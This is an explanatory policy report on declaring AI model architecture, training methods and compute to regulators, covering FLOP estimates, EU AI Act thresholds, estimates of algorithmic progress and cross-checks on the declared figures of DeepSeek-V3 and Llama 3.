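# Whether AI model architecture and algorithmic methods should be declared to regulators

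## What would a developer declare, and who would see it?

Governments that regulate advanced AI need a way to tell which models deserve attention. Most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because developers can count it and usually know it in advance. Some laws and proposals also call for developers to declare a model's architecture, meaning its structure, and the methods used to train it. A declaration is a formal statement to an authority about a model or a training run. Developers object that some of these details are unpublished and valuable.

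### The parts of a model and its training

The models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and "the weights" usually means the file that holds them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national registers of advanced models, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Parameter count already matters in law. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission cites a recital that treats a billion parameters, together with large-scale training data, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

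Architecture covers the kinds of layers a model has, how they connect and how large they are. GPT-3 is a transformer, a design whose layers weigh each piece of a text against other pieces, and has 96 layers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has 48 transformer blocks plus components for biological sequences. McKernon and colleagues use these two examples to show that models can share a general architecture but differ sharply in the details. A developer that declared only "transformer" would therefore give a regulator very little information about its model.

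A dense model uses practically all of its parameters to process every piece of text. The Qwen3 models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) are dense, apart from the table that converts text into numbers. A mixture-of-experts model has sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a gating function that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as the total number of parameters or as the number active at a time. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total but activates only about 13 billion at a time.

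Those pieces of text are called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Context length is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. A model with a context length of 8,000 tokens cannot process a 20,000-token contract all at once, so someone has to split it up first.

Training comes in stages. The first, pretraining, sets the model's parameters using an enormous body of data. A language model usually learns to predict the next token. After "the capital of France is", for example, training adjusts the parameters to make "Paris" more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model might write eight answers to one mathematics problem, and training would favour those that reached the right result. Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train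 another, the student. A small student might learn to translate by imitating the probabilities that a large teacher assigns to each possible next token.

Real training runs combine these procedures. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes six stages even for a small, fully open model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters. The stages were pretraining, a middle stage of training, an extension of the context length, training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning combined with distillation from several teacher models.

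### How to count compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate needs only two numbers:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) splits the factor of six into two parts. Running the text through the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, gives the example of 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

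For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* is the number of active parameters. A model of Mixtral's size would need about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. Using the total count by mistake would give 2.8 × 10²³, more than three times the correct figure. An authority checking a compute figure against a model's size therefore has to know whether the model is a mixture of experts.

Distillation and reinforcement learning complicate the sum. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* adds a term for each:

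$$C = 6N_sD + 2N_tD + 2N_sD_{gen}$$

Here *N*ₛ is the size of the student, *N*ₜ is the size of the teacher, and *D*gen is the number of tokens the model processes while writing its own practice answers. If the 3-billion-parameter model has a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scores the whole trillion tokens, the student's training still takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, while the teacher's scoring takes 6 × 10²². The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Two honest developers could declare quite different figures for the same run, depending on what they thought they had to include.

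A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, a review or a ban applies. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence. It would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. The 3-billion-parameter model would need approval under the treaty, though its training compute is less than a five-hundredth of the EU threshold.

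### An invented declaration

Suppose a developer called Northlight declares one training run. Everything in the table is made up, and the fields are ordered roughly from harmless to highly sensitive.

| Field | Northlight's entry | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Text in, text out | Nobody; every user can see it |
| Architecture family | Transformer, mixture of experts | Hardly anyone; the design is common |
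| Context length | 256,000 tokens | Hardly anyone; customers need to know it |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which 1.2 × 10²⁵ for pretraining | Rivals guessing at Northlight's budget |
| Parameters | 1.2 trillion total, 100 billion active | Rivals guessing what each answer costs to produce |
| Pretraining data | 20 trillion tokens | Rivals deciding how to balance model size against data |
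| Layers and experts | 80 layers, 256 experts in each, 8 active; a new gating rule, in full | Rivals building a similar model |
| Distillation | Teacher with 300 billion active parameters, not released; scored 0.5 trillion tokens | Rivals, who would also learn that a larger model exists |
| Reinforcement learning recipe | 400,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each, the grading code, the order of stages, the settings that failed | Anyone who wants the same abilities for less money |

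Northlight could not always keep a field secret by leaving it blank. If it declared the pretraining compute and the active parameters but withheld the amount of data, a reader could divide the compute, 1.2 × 10²⁵, by six times the 100 billion active parameters and get 20 trillion tokens. The recipe in the bottom row, however, could not be calculated from the other rows.

Proposals differ in how much of the table they would have developers declare. McKernon and colleagues would require both parameter counts, the compute, the number of tokens, and the number and types of layers. They would exclude precise configurations, because they think a description should let an expert distinguish the model from similar ones but not replicate it. The EU's *Annex XI* goes further down the table, to training techniques and the reasons for key design choices, although the *Model Documentation Form* accepts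 general descriptions of a few hundred words at most. Scher and colleagues want all the training data and all the training code, which contains Northlight's recipe even if a form has no field for it.

### Who reads it

Much of the dispute over secrecy comes from failing to distinguish between the people who might read a declaration. Rivals can read anything that is made public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that openness can cause a company to lose its competitive advantage, but holds that disclosure practices are still so immature that some improvements are possible without that loss. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would show the public almost nothing beyond a search page confirming that a developer had registered a particular model.

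A national regulator can read a declaration under a duty of secrecy. In the EU, *Article 78* of the AI Act requires authorities to protect source code and trade secrets (roughly, valuable information that a company keeps confidential). They may request only what is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, an opinion piece, the practising lawyer Gauci argues that confidential disclosure to an authority is different from publication, and criticises the Act for failing to separate them. The criticism is a little unfair, since the Act does send detailed documentation to authorities and only a summary of training content to the public. Gauci is more persuasive in arguing that companies can delay a regulator's work by invoking secrecy against it. *Model Maps* (2026), which proposes a way of documenting which models and datasets a model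 descends from, likewise warns that trade-secret claims leave regulators and auditors knowing less than developers do.

*Article 78* also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

Declaring methods to an international verifying body is harder to accept, because its staff may come from rival states. Scher and colleagues propose that, above 10²² FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China must both be physically present and must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The body would also share information about declared runs with both governments. An American developer that declared a method to this body could therefore be declaring it to China, and a Chinese developer could be declaring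 it to the United States, even if the body kept the method confidential from the public.

### Filed, kept or inspected

A developer may have to file information with the authority without being asked. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold but need not describe the methods. A developer may still choose to describe them, because the same article lets it argue that its model's "specific characteristics" make it safe despite the compute.

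*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice later give the Commission's AI Office a fuller report, due by the time the model goes on the market. It includes a high-level account of the model's architecture and training method. The report arrives early enough to inform a decision about release, but only after training is over, whereas the draft treaty requires a report before training starts.

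Other documents stay with the developer until an authority asks for them. Under *Article 53*, the developer writes the technical documentation, keeps it up to date and supplies it on request. Regulators then hold fewer secrets at any one time, so a thief would find less in their files. But regulators have to know when to ask, and an authority that has never heard of a new training method may have no reason to.

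In an inspection, the authority examines the model directly. *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends this to the weights, the computers that host the model and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may even tell the developer to switch off logs that would record what its evaluators did, which guards against the developer watching the evaluation and adapting to it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead log the inspectors' access to data and forbid them to take any of it out of the building, to guard against theft. Inspectors could still remember what they read, and a good training idea may be short enough to remember.

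### The dispute

Supporters of declaration argue that an authority cannot judge a model from compute alone. McKernon and colleagues point out that a model with fewer parameters and a more efficient architecture might outperform a larger one. *Article 51, EU AI Act* tells the Commission to revise its thresholds in light of "algorithmic improvements", which is difficult if nobody reports them. Opponents reply that the missing details are exactly the ones most worth stealing. McKernon and colleagues partly agree, and urge extreme caution in storing anything that could help someone advance the most capable models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which argues that regulators should know more about the models companies use in-house, concedes that openness about AI research could speed up a race between developers, but calls the risk minimal because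 openness also improves oversight. Better oversight is a reason to expect a large benefit, but it leaves open how likely a leak is. A regulator most needs to hear about methods that get much more capability out of the same compute, and a competitor would want those methods for the same reason. The two sides still disagree about whether a description can be detailed enough to warn the regulator but too coarse for a competitor to use.

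## Why is training compute not enough to judge a model?

Laws use training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, because nobody can measure the danger reliably, least of all before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for this. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and will do so anyway because a large run costs millions of dollars. The figure is also hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model do badly on one particular test without losing much, but cutting the compute and changing nothing else produces a weaker model.

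Compute is expensive, so rules based on it apply to few companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips at 2024 prices costs about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for one of 10²⁶. Few universities or small companies spend that much on one model.

Another advantage of measuring compute is that an outsider can check the figure without learning the developer's algorithmic secrets. A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer did without seeing the customer's code, data or architecture.

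Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's risk because several uncertain steps connect the two. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Even the link from compute to loss holds only for a given set of methods, and methods keep improving. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, as it used for GPT-3 five years earlier, so a compute threshold would treat the two models alike. Yet *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

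### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Researchers express it through effective compute:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = g \times C$$

Here *C* is the training compute a developer uses, and *g* is the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. Capability depends on the product of the two, called effective compute, but a threshold measures only *C*. If new methods reach a given capability with a fifth of the compute it took in 2023, then *g* is 5, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 terms.

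If efficiency improves by a factor *r* every year, then after *t* years *g* equals *r* multiplied by itself *t* times. The compute needed for a fixed capability, which starts at *C*₀, falls accordingly:

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on *r*, and researchers disagree about it a great deal.

### The historical estimate

The figure that people usually quote comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's parameter count, amount of training data and score at predicting standard collections of text. They began with an established formula for loss:

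$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* and *D* are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. More parameters or more data bring the loss down towards a floor, *E*. The researchers then let each parameter and token count for more each year, and looked for the yearly growth that best fitted the 231 models.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from about fivefold a year to less than twofold. Switching from older designs to the transformer brought an estimated improvement equal to using 7.2 times more compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That one change, which a developer could have declared in a word, matched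 nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

These numbers stop in 2023, so they are out of date, and they leave out everything that happens after pretraining. They also can't be used to distinguish better algorithms from better data, because either one lets a model learn more from the same number of tokens.

### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures algorithmic progress using tests of ability instead of text prediction. Because any one test soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart, it combines 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability. It then estimates how far extra compute alone moves a model up that scale, using three families of Meta's Llama models that share the same methods and data within each family. It attributes the remaining improvement to algorithmic progress, with a central estimate of sixfold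 a year.

The estimate depends heavily on those three families, which contain only twelve models in total. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of fourfold progress, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. The full range is from no progress to fiftyfold.

Regulators may care more about how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also worked on the draft treaty, estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability score falls. For each score, Scher finds the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. A line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute for that score. The median across scores was sixteenfold, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of the data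 was about sixtyfold.

Estimates from individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is too wide a range to inspire much confidence. A critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models known for using a lot of compute inefficiently, caused the high figures. Scher removed both in response, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. Scher's own forecast is twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. A simpler comparison in the same post is easier to trust. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better.

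In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from small transformers and measured how much more training compute the models then needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, reduced it 7.9-fold together, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains are multiplied. Even with published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023.

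Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They projected a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

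Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the projection assumes that the result holds across five further powers of ten. If it does, a single yearly rate of efficiency improvement makes little sense, because the rate depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever more compute become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary dense transformer, which gives a yearly rate of zero.

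Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of methods and data, which the 2024 study could not do. They trained models on combinations of published model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by 3.7. Between the 2019 pair and the 2025 pair, the compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn against concluding that architecture hardly matters. They think its main contribution was making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show.

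The table converts each rate into the time it would take for the compute needed for a given capability to fall a hundredfold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 recipes and data | 1.57× | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments projected to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
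| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models, scored on 38 tests | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including training after pretraining | 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI | Later developers catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower already knows the result is possible and can train on the leader's output. The 2024 estimate and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han cover only pretraining, while the sixfold estimate from 38 tests and Scher's catch-up figures capture at least some of the gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The choice of test also matters, because developers can train towards popular benchmarks, which makes a model look more efficient than users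 find it in everyday use. The two lowest figures in the table come from experiments on small models, which would miss any gain that appears only at scale.

The rest of the disagreement comes from poor data. Leading developers often don't disclose their training compute, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models and to guesses about how much compute those models used. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give an implausible 244-million-fold efficiency gain per year.

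The statistical methods have problems too. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. One of its authors, writing for Epoch AI, now says that this is clearly false and that, based on a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill, the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI still estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025. The safest reading is that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling severalfold each year, and that nobody can responsibly give a more precise number.

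### How a threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a developer could reach it with 10²² FLOP, a hundredth as much, after about 4.2 years. If the factor is ten, it would take two years. These two amounts of compute are the thresholds in the draft treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that the parties may have to change them.

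If a model is just above a compute threshold, rivals can match it from below the threshold even sooner. Northlight, the invented developer, trained its model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a rival could match that model's capabilities from below the threshold about three months later, and the law would not presume that the rival's model was as capable.

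The formula becomes less reliable as the compute shrinks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones, however many modern techniques a developer applies. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains need large training runs, the fall in required compute should slow as training runs get smaller. The Qwen models show that a tenfold fall has happened, but extending the trend to a thousandfold or millionfold fall is speculation.

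### Computation at the time of use

Developers and users can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more compute on each task. Running a trained model is called inference. At two operations per active parameter for each token, Northlight's model uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. The answer may be much better, but the training compute in Northlight's declaration stays the same.

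A user can also have the model try repeatedly. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in every ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts will include at least one success about 88% of the time. When the user can check the answers, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, this is nearly as good as having a model that solves 88% of the problems on the first try.

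*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could defeat training thresholds by lifting a model from below the threshold to the level of the models above it. The paper also notes that many techniques reach a plateau, so a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times the usual computation. In the example above, a model with no chance of solving the problem would gain nothing from twenty attempts. But researchers can raise the plateau, for instance by training models to write out long working before they answer, as reasoning models do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made the models much more expensive to run.

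The smaller Qwen model took a tenth of the compute to train, but Scher notes that it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress in the evidence on catch-up therefore comes from shifting costs from the developer, who trains the model, to the user, who runs it.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold rules and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of performance. That makes sense for researchers comparing models, but it would be awkward in a law because the amount of inference depends on what customers ask for and how much they will pay, and nobody knows either when training begins. A threshold that included inference would lose the early warning that made compute attractive.

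### The case for keeping thresholds

Heim and Koessler knew in 2024 that algorithms were improving, but they still defended compute thresholds because they proposed using them only to separate the few models worth examining from the many that are not. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the authority and tests the model, and the results help determine which safeguards it needs. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer does some unnecessary testing.

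The argument for compute thresholds is strongest for the most advanced models. A small company that learns a new technique may match last year's leading model, but the leading developer can apply the same technique to a far larger training run. If the largest gains need scale, the leader benefits more. The most capable model of a given year will therefore probably be above any sensible threshold. *Beyond Training* criticizes thresholds but also keeps them as a first screen for highly capable models.

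Training compute is a much less useful guide to dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI gives the example of a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. If software progress is fast, novices could soon afford to train such a model themselves. Its capability would be just as dangerous even if the leading developers had moved far ahead by then.

Legislators can revise a threshold, but these two concerns call for opposite revisions. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and is reviewed after three years. The threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to keep covering the same capability, if the compute needed for that capability fell to a third each year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs around $260,000, so the law would cover many small companies and university groups. The threshold would have to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶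 FLOP to keep covering only the leading models, if their compute kept growing fourfold a year as it had up to 2024. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as following the leading models, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced ones.

Other proposals focus on how often to revise the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests a review every three or six months. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, requires reviews on a fixed cycle, and would eventually define covered models by what they can do. Frequent reviews help only if the regulator knows roughly how fast methods are improving. To keep a compute threshold tied to the same level of capability,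 the regulator would have to divide it by 9 after two years if methods improve threefold a year, and by 100 if they improve tenfold a year.

### What declared methods would have to add

Supporters of declaration can use this uncertainty as an argument. The published rates are industry averages, and some developers have better algorithms and data than others. If Northlight had discovered something new, a regulator that applied an average value of *g* would underestimate its model, and only Northlight could tell the regulator about the discovery.

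But the regulator could not work out *g* just by reading about Northlight's new gating rule. Somebody would have to train models with and without the rule and compare them, and a comparison of small models can mislead. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a regulator that had received a full description of the transformer in 2017 and tested it on very small models would have recorded a gain of about eightfold. At the scale of that year's larger training runs, the gain was already about 77-fold. Northlight may have run its own comparisons at a larger scale, and it could report those measurements, perhaps without describing the method.

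A regulator could also learn a good deal about *r* without asking developers to declare their methods. Much of the uncertainty in the published estimates comes from missing compute figures. A regulator that received honest compute figures and test results from every large developer could estimate *r* better than outside researchers can.

Training compute may leave out something more important than methods. In Patel and Han's experiments, most of the saving came from better data, which a declaration limited to architecture and algorithms would omit. The extra capability from inference depends partly on what users do after the developer files the declaration. The shortcomings of compute show that a regulator needs more information, but not that the missing information is architecture and training methods.

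## What would a regulator learn from each declared item?

Knowing a model's architecture helps a regulator check a compute figure more than it helps them predict what the model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a language model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, illustrates both points because the company published the weights and most of the relevant numbers.

### Parameters and mixture of experts

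DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The usual estimate, six times the active parameters times the training tokens, gives:

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

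With the total parameter count instead, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator that knew only the total would therefore put the model at about six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when its pretraining took about a third of the threshold.

The mistake would be easy to make because the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, writes the formula using the total number of parameters. It offers this formula only for dense language models and gives no version for a mixture of experts.

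The total is still useful, because it determines the size of the weights file. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's parameters at about 1,250 gigabytes when each one takes up 16 bits. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a thief who copied the file would need more than one such server to run the model at that precision. A regulator could use the total to judge who could run stolen weights.

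Neither count is a good guide to capability. Llama 3 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the formula predicts. Llama has fewer total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but eleven times as many active ones, and it took more than eleven times the compute. Yet the two companies report nearly equal MMLU scores, 88.6 for Llama and 88.5 for DeepSeek-V3. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Llama scored 51.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little, but a regulator that ranked the models by compute would have expected Llama to be far ahead.

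The mixture-of-experts design probably explains part of DeepSeek's saving. DeepSeek also used different data, trained the model to predict more than one token at a time, and taught it with a separate reasoning model. Meta chose a dense design to keep training stable, so another developer that declares a dense design may have chosen it for the same reason.

The gating function is more sensitive than the counts. If it sends most tokens to a few experts, the others are wasted. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the gating function chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones by a fixed amount.

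DeepSeek published this method. If it had kept the method secret, a rival could have learned the main idea from the two-sentence description above. McKernon and colleagues want developers to declare significant departures from standard designs, but a developer can hardly declare an idea this short without revealing it.

### Checking the figures against each other

A developer cannot easily falsify one declared number without making it inconsistent with the others. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip hours (9.6 × 10⁹ seconds) of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. Dividing the pretraining compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip.

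The European Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second as the H100's peak speed. DeepSeek would therefore have run its chips at about 35% of their peak, slightly below the 38% to 43% that Meta reports for Llama 3. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, each chip would have needed to do about 6,200 trillion operations per second. That would have been impossible even at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of its arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak. A regulator with the chip hours could have ruled out the larger compute figure without examining the model.

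This check also works in the other direction, as a way to estimate compute without any architectural details. The European Commission gives the formula:

$$C = n \times t \times h \times u$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *t* is the training time in seconds, *h* is each chip's peak speed, and *u* is the average fraction of that speed used. If *u* is 50%, as in the Commission's worked examples, the formula gives 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, 44% more than the estimate from its architecture. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, so the Commission's two methods can give results that differ by more than the allowed error unless the developer measures *u*.

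The margin matters most near a threshold. If the true figure were 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU's threshold, a developer could report 9.9 × 10²⁴ and still be within 30% of it. The guidelines require the developer's best judgement, so they don't allow developers to use the margin to round down, but a regulator would struggle to prove that one had. The problem could affect many companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

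McKernon and colleagues propose tighter margins of 10% for compute and total parameters and 5% for training tokens. If the 10% margin also applied to active parameters, the product of active parameters and training tokens could be up to 15.5% too high. A regulator should therefore tolerate a mismatch of that size between the product and the declared compute, but should ask for an explanation if they differ by a factor of two.

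A regulator could work out some details of a model from others that are declared. A conventional dense transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For example, Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the formula gives 406 billion parameters. McKernon and colleagues leave out precise configurations, but this would not keep the width of a dense model of this type secret, because anyone with the parameter count and the number of layers could calculate it to within about 1%.

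A developer could still tell a consistent lie. Suppose DeepSeek had reported half its actual token count and compute. Its chips would have appeared to run at about 17% of their peak, which is suspiciously slow but possible for a badly managed cluster. If it had also reported half its chip hours, the three figures would have agreed. The regulator needs at least one number the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's record of chip hours, or a cryptographic check on the training run itself.

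### Context length

The first Llama models had a context length of 2,048 tokens, and Llama 4 reached 10 million, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) equates 128,000 tokens with 300 to 400 pages of a book, and a million tokens with about an hour of video. A long context lets a user give a model a large program or a whole set of case files at once, and lets a model working on a long task keep its earlier steps available.

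Context length also limits how much a model can write before it answers. A model with a context of 8,000 tokens cannot produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning unless it discards or summarises the earlier parts. The declared context length therefore gives a regulator some information, which training compute does not, about how far extra computation at the time of use could improve a model.

A longer context can raise the training compute too. The rule of six times parameters times tokens leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. When a text doubles in length, the model has twice as many tokens to process and twice as many earlier tokens to compare each one with, so attention takes four times the work. For an ordinary transformer with *k* layers of width *w*, trained on texts of *T* tokens, the fuller formula is:

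$$C \approx 6D\,(N + kwT)$$

*N* and *D* are again the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. The attention term is the count in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* multiplied by three, because training takes about three times the work of running the model. For Llama 3 405B, *kwT* is about 17 billion at 8,000 tokens, which makes attention 4% of the total. At 128,000 tokens, *kwT* is 264 billion and attention's share is just under 40%. At a million tokens, the share is 84%. The paper reports that the same model, running on 128 chips, took 3.8 seconds to read 128,000 tokens and 77 seconds to read a million, which is about twenty times as long for about eight times as much text.

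Developers may count attention in different ways. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that some common formulas include comparisons with later tokens, which the model must ignore. Including these doubles the attention term, so its share for Llama would be about 8% at 8,000 tokens and 57% at 128,000.

These shares overstate the problem for training, because developers rarely train at the full context length throughout. Meta trained Llama 3 405B mostly on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, because attention over longer texts takes so much compute, and then lengthened the context in six steps over about 800 billion tokens. A regulator that assumed 128,000 tokens throughout would estimate 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Even if Meta had used the full length for all 800 billion tokens, attention in that stage would have added only about 3% to the total. DeepSeek spent 4% of its chip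 hours on extending the context. To correct a compute figure, a regulator needs the lengths that the developer used in training, because an estimate based on the advertised maximum could be badly wrong.

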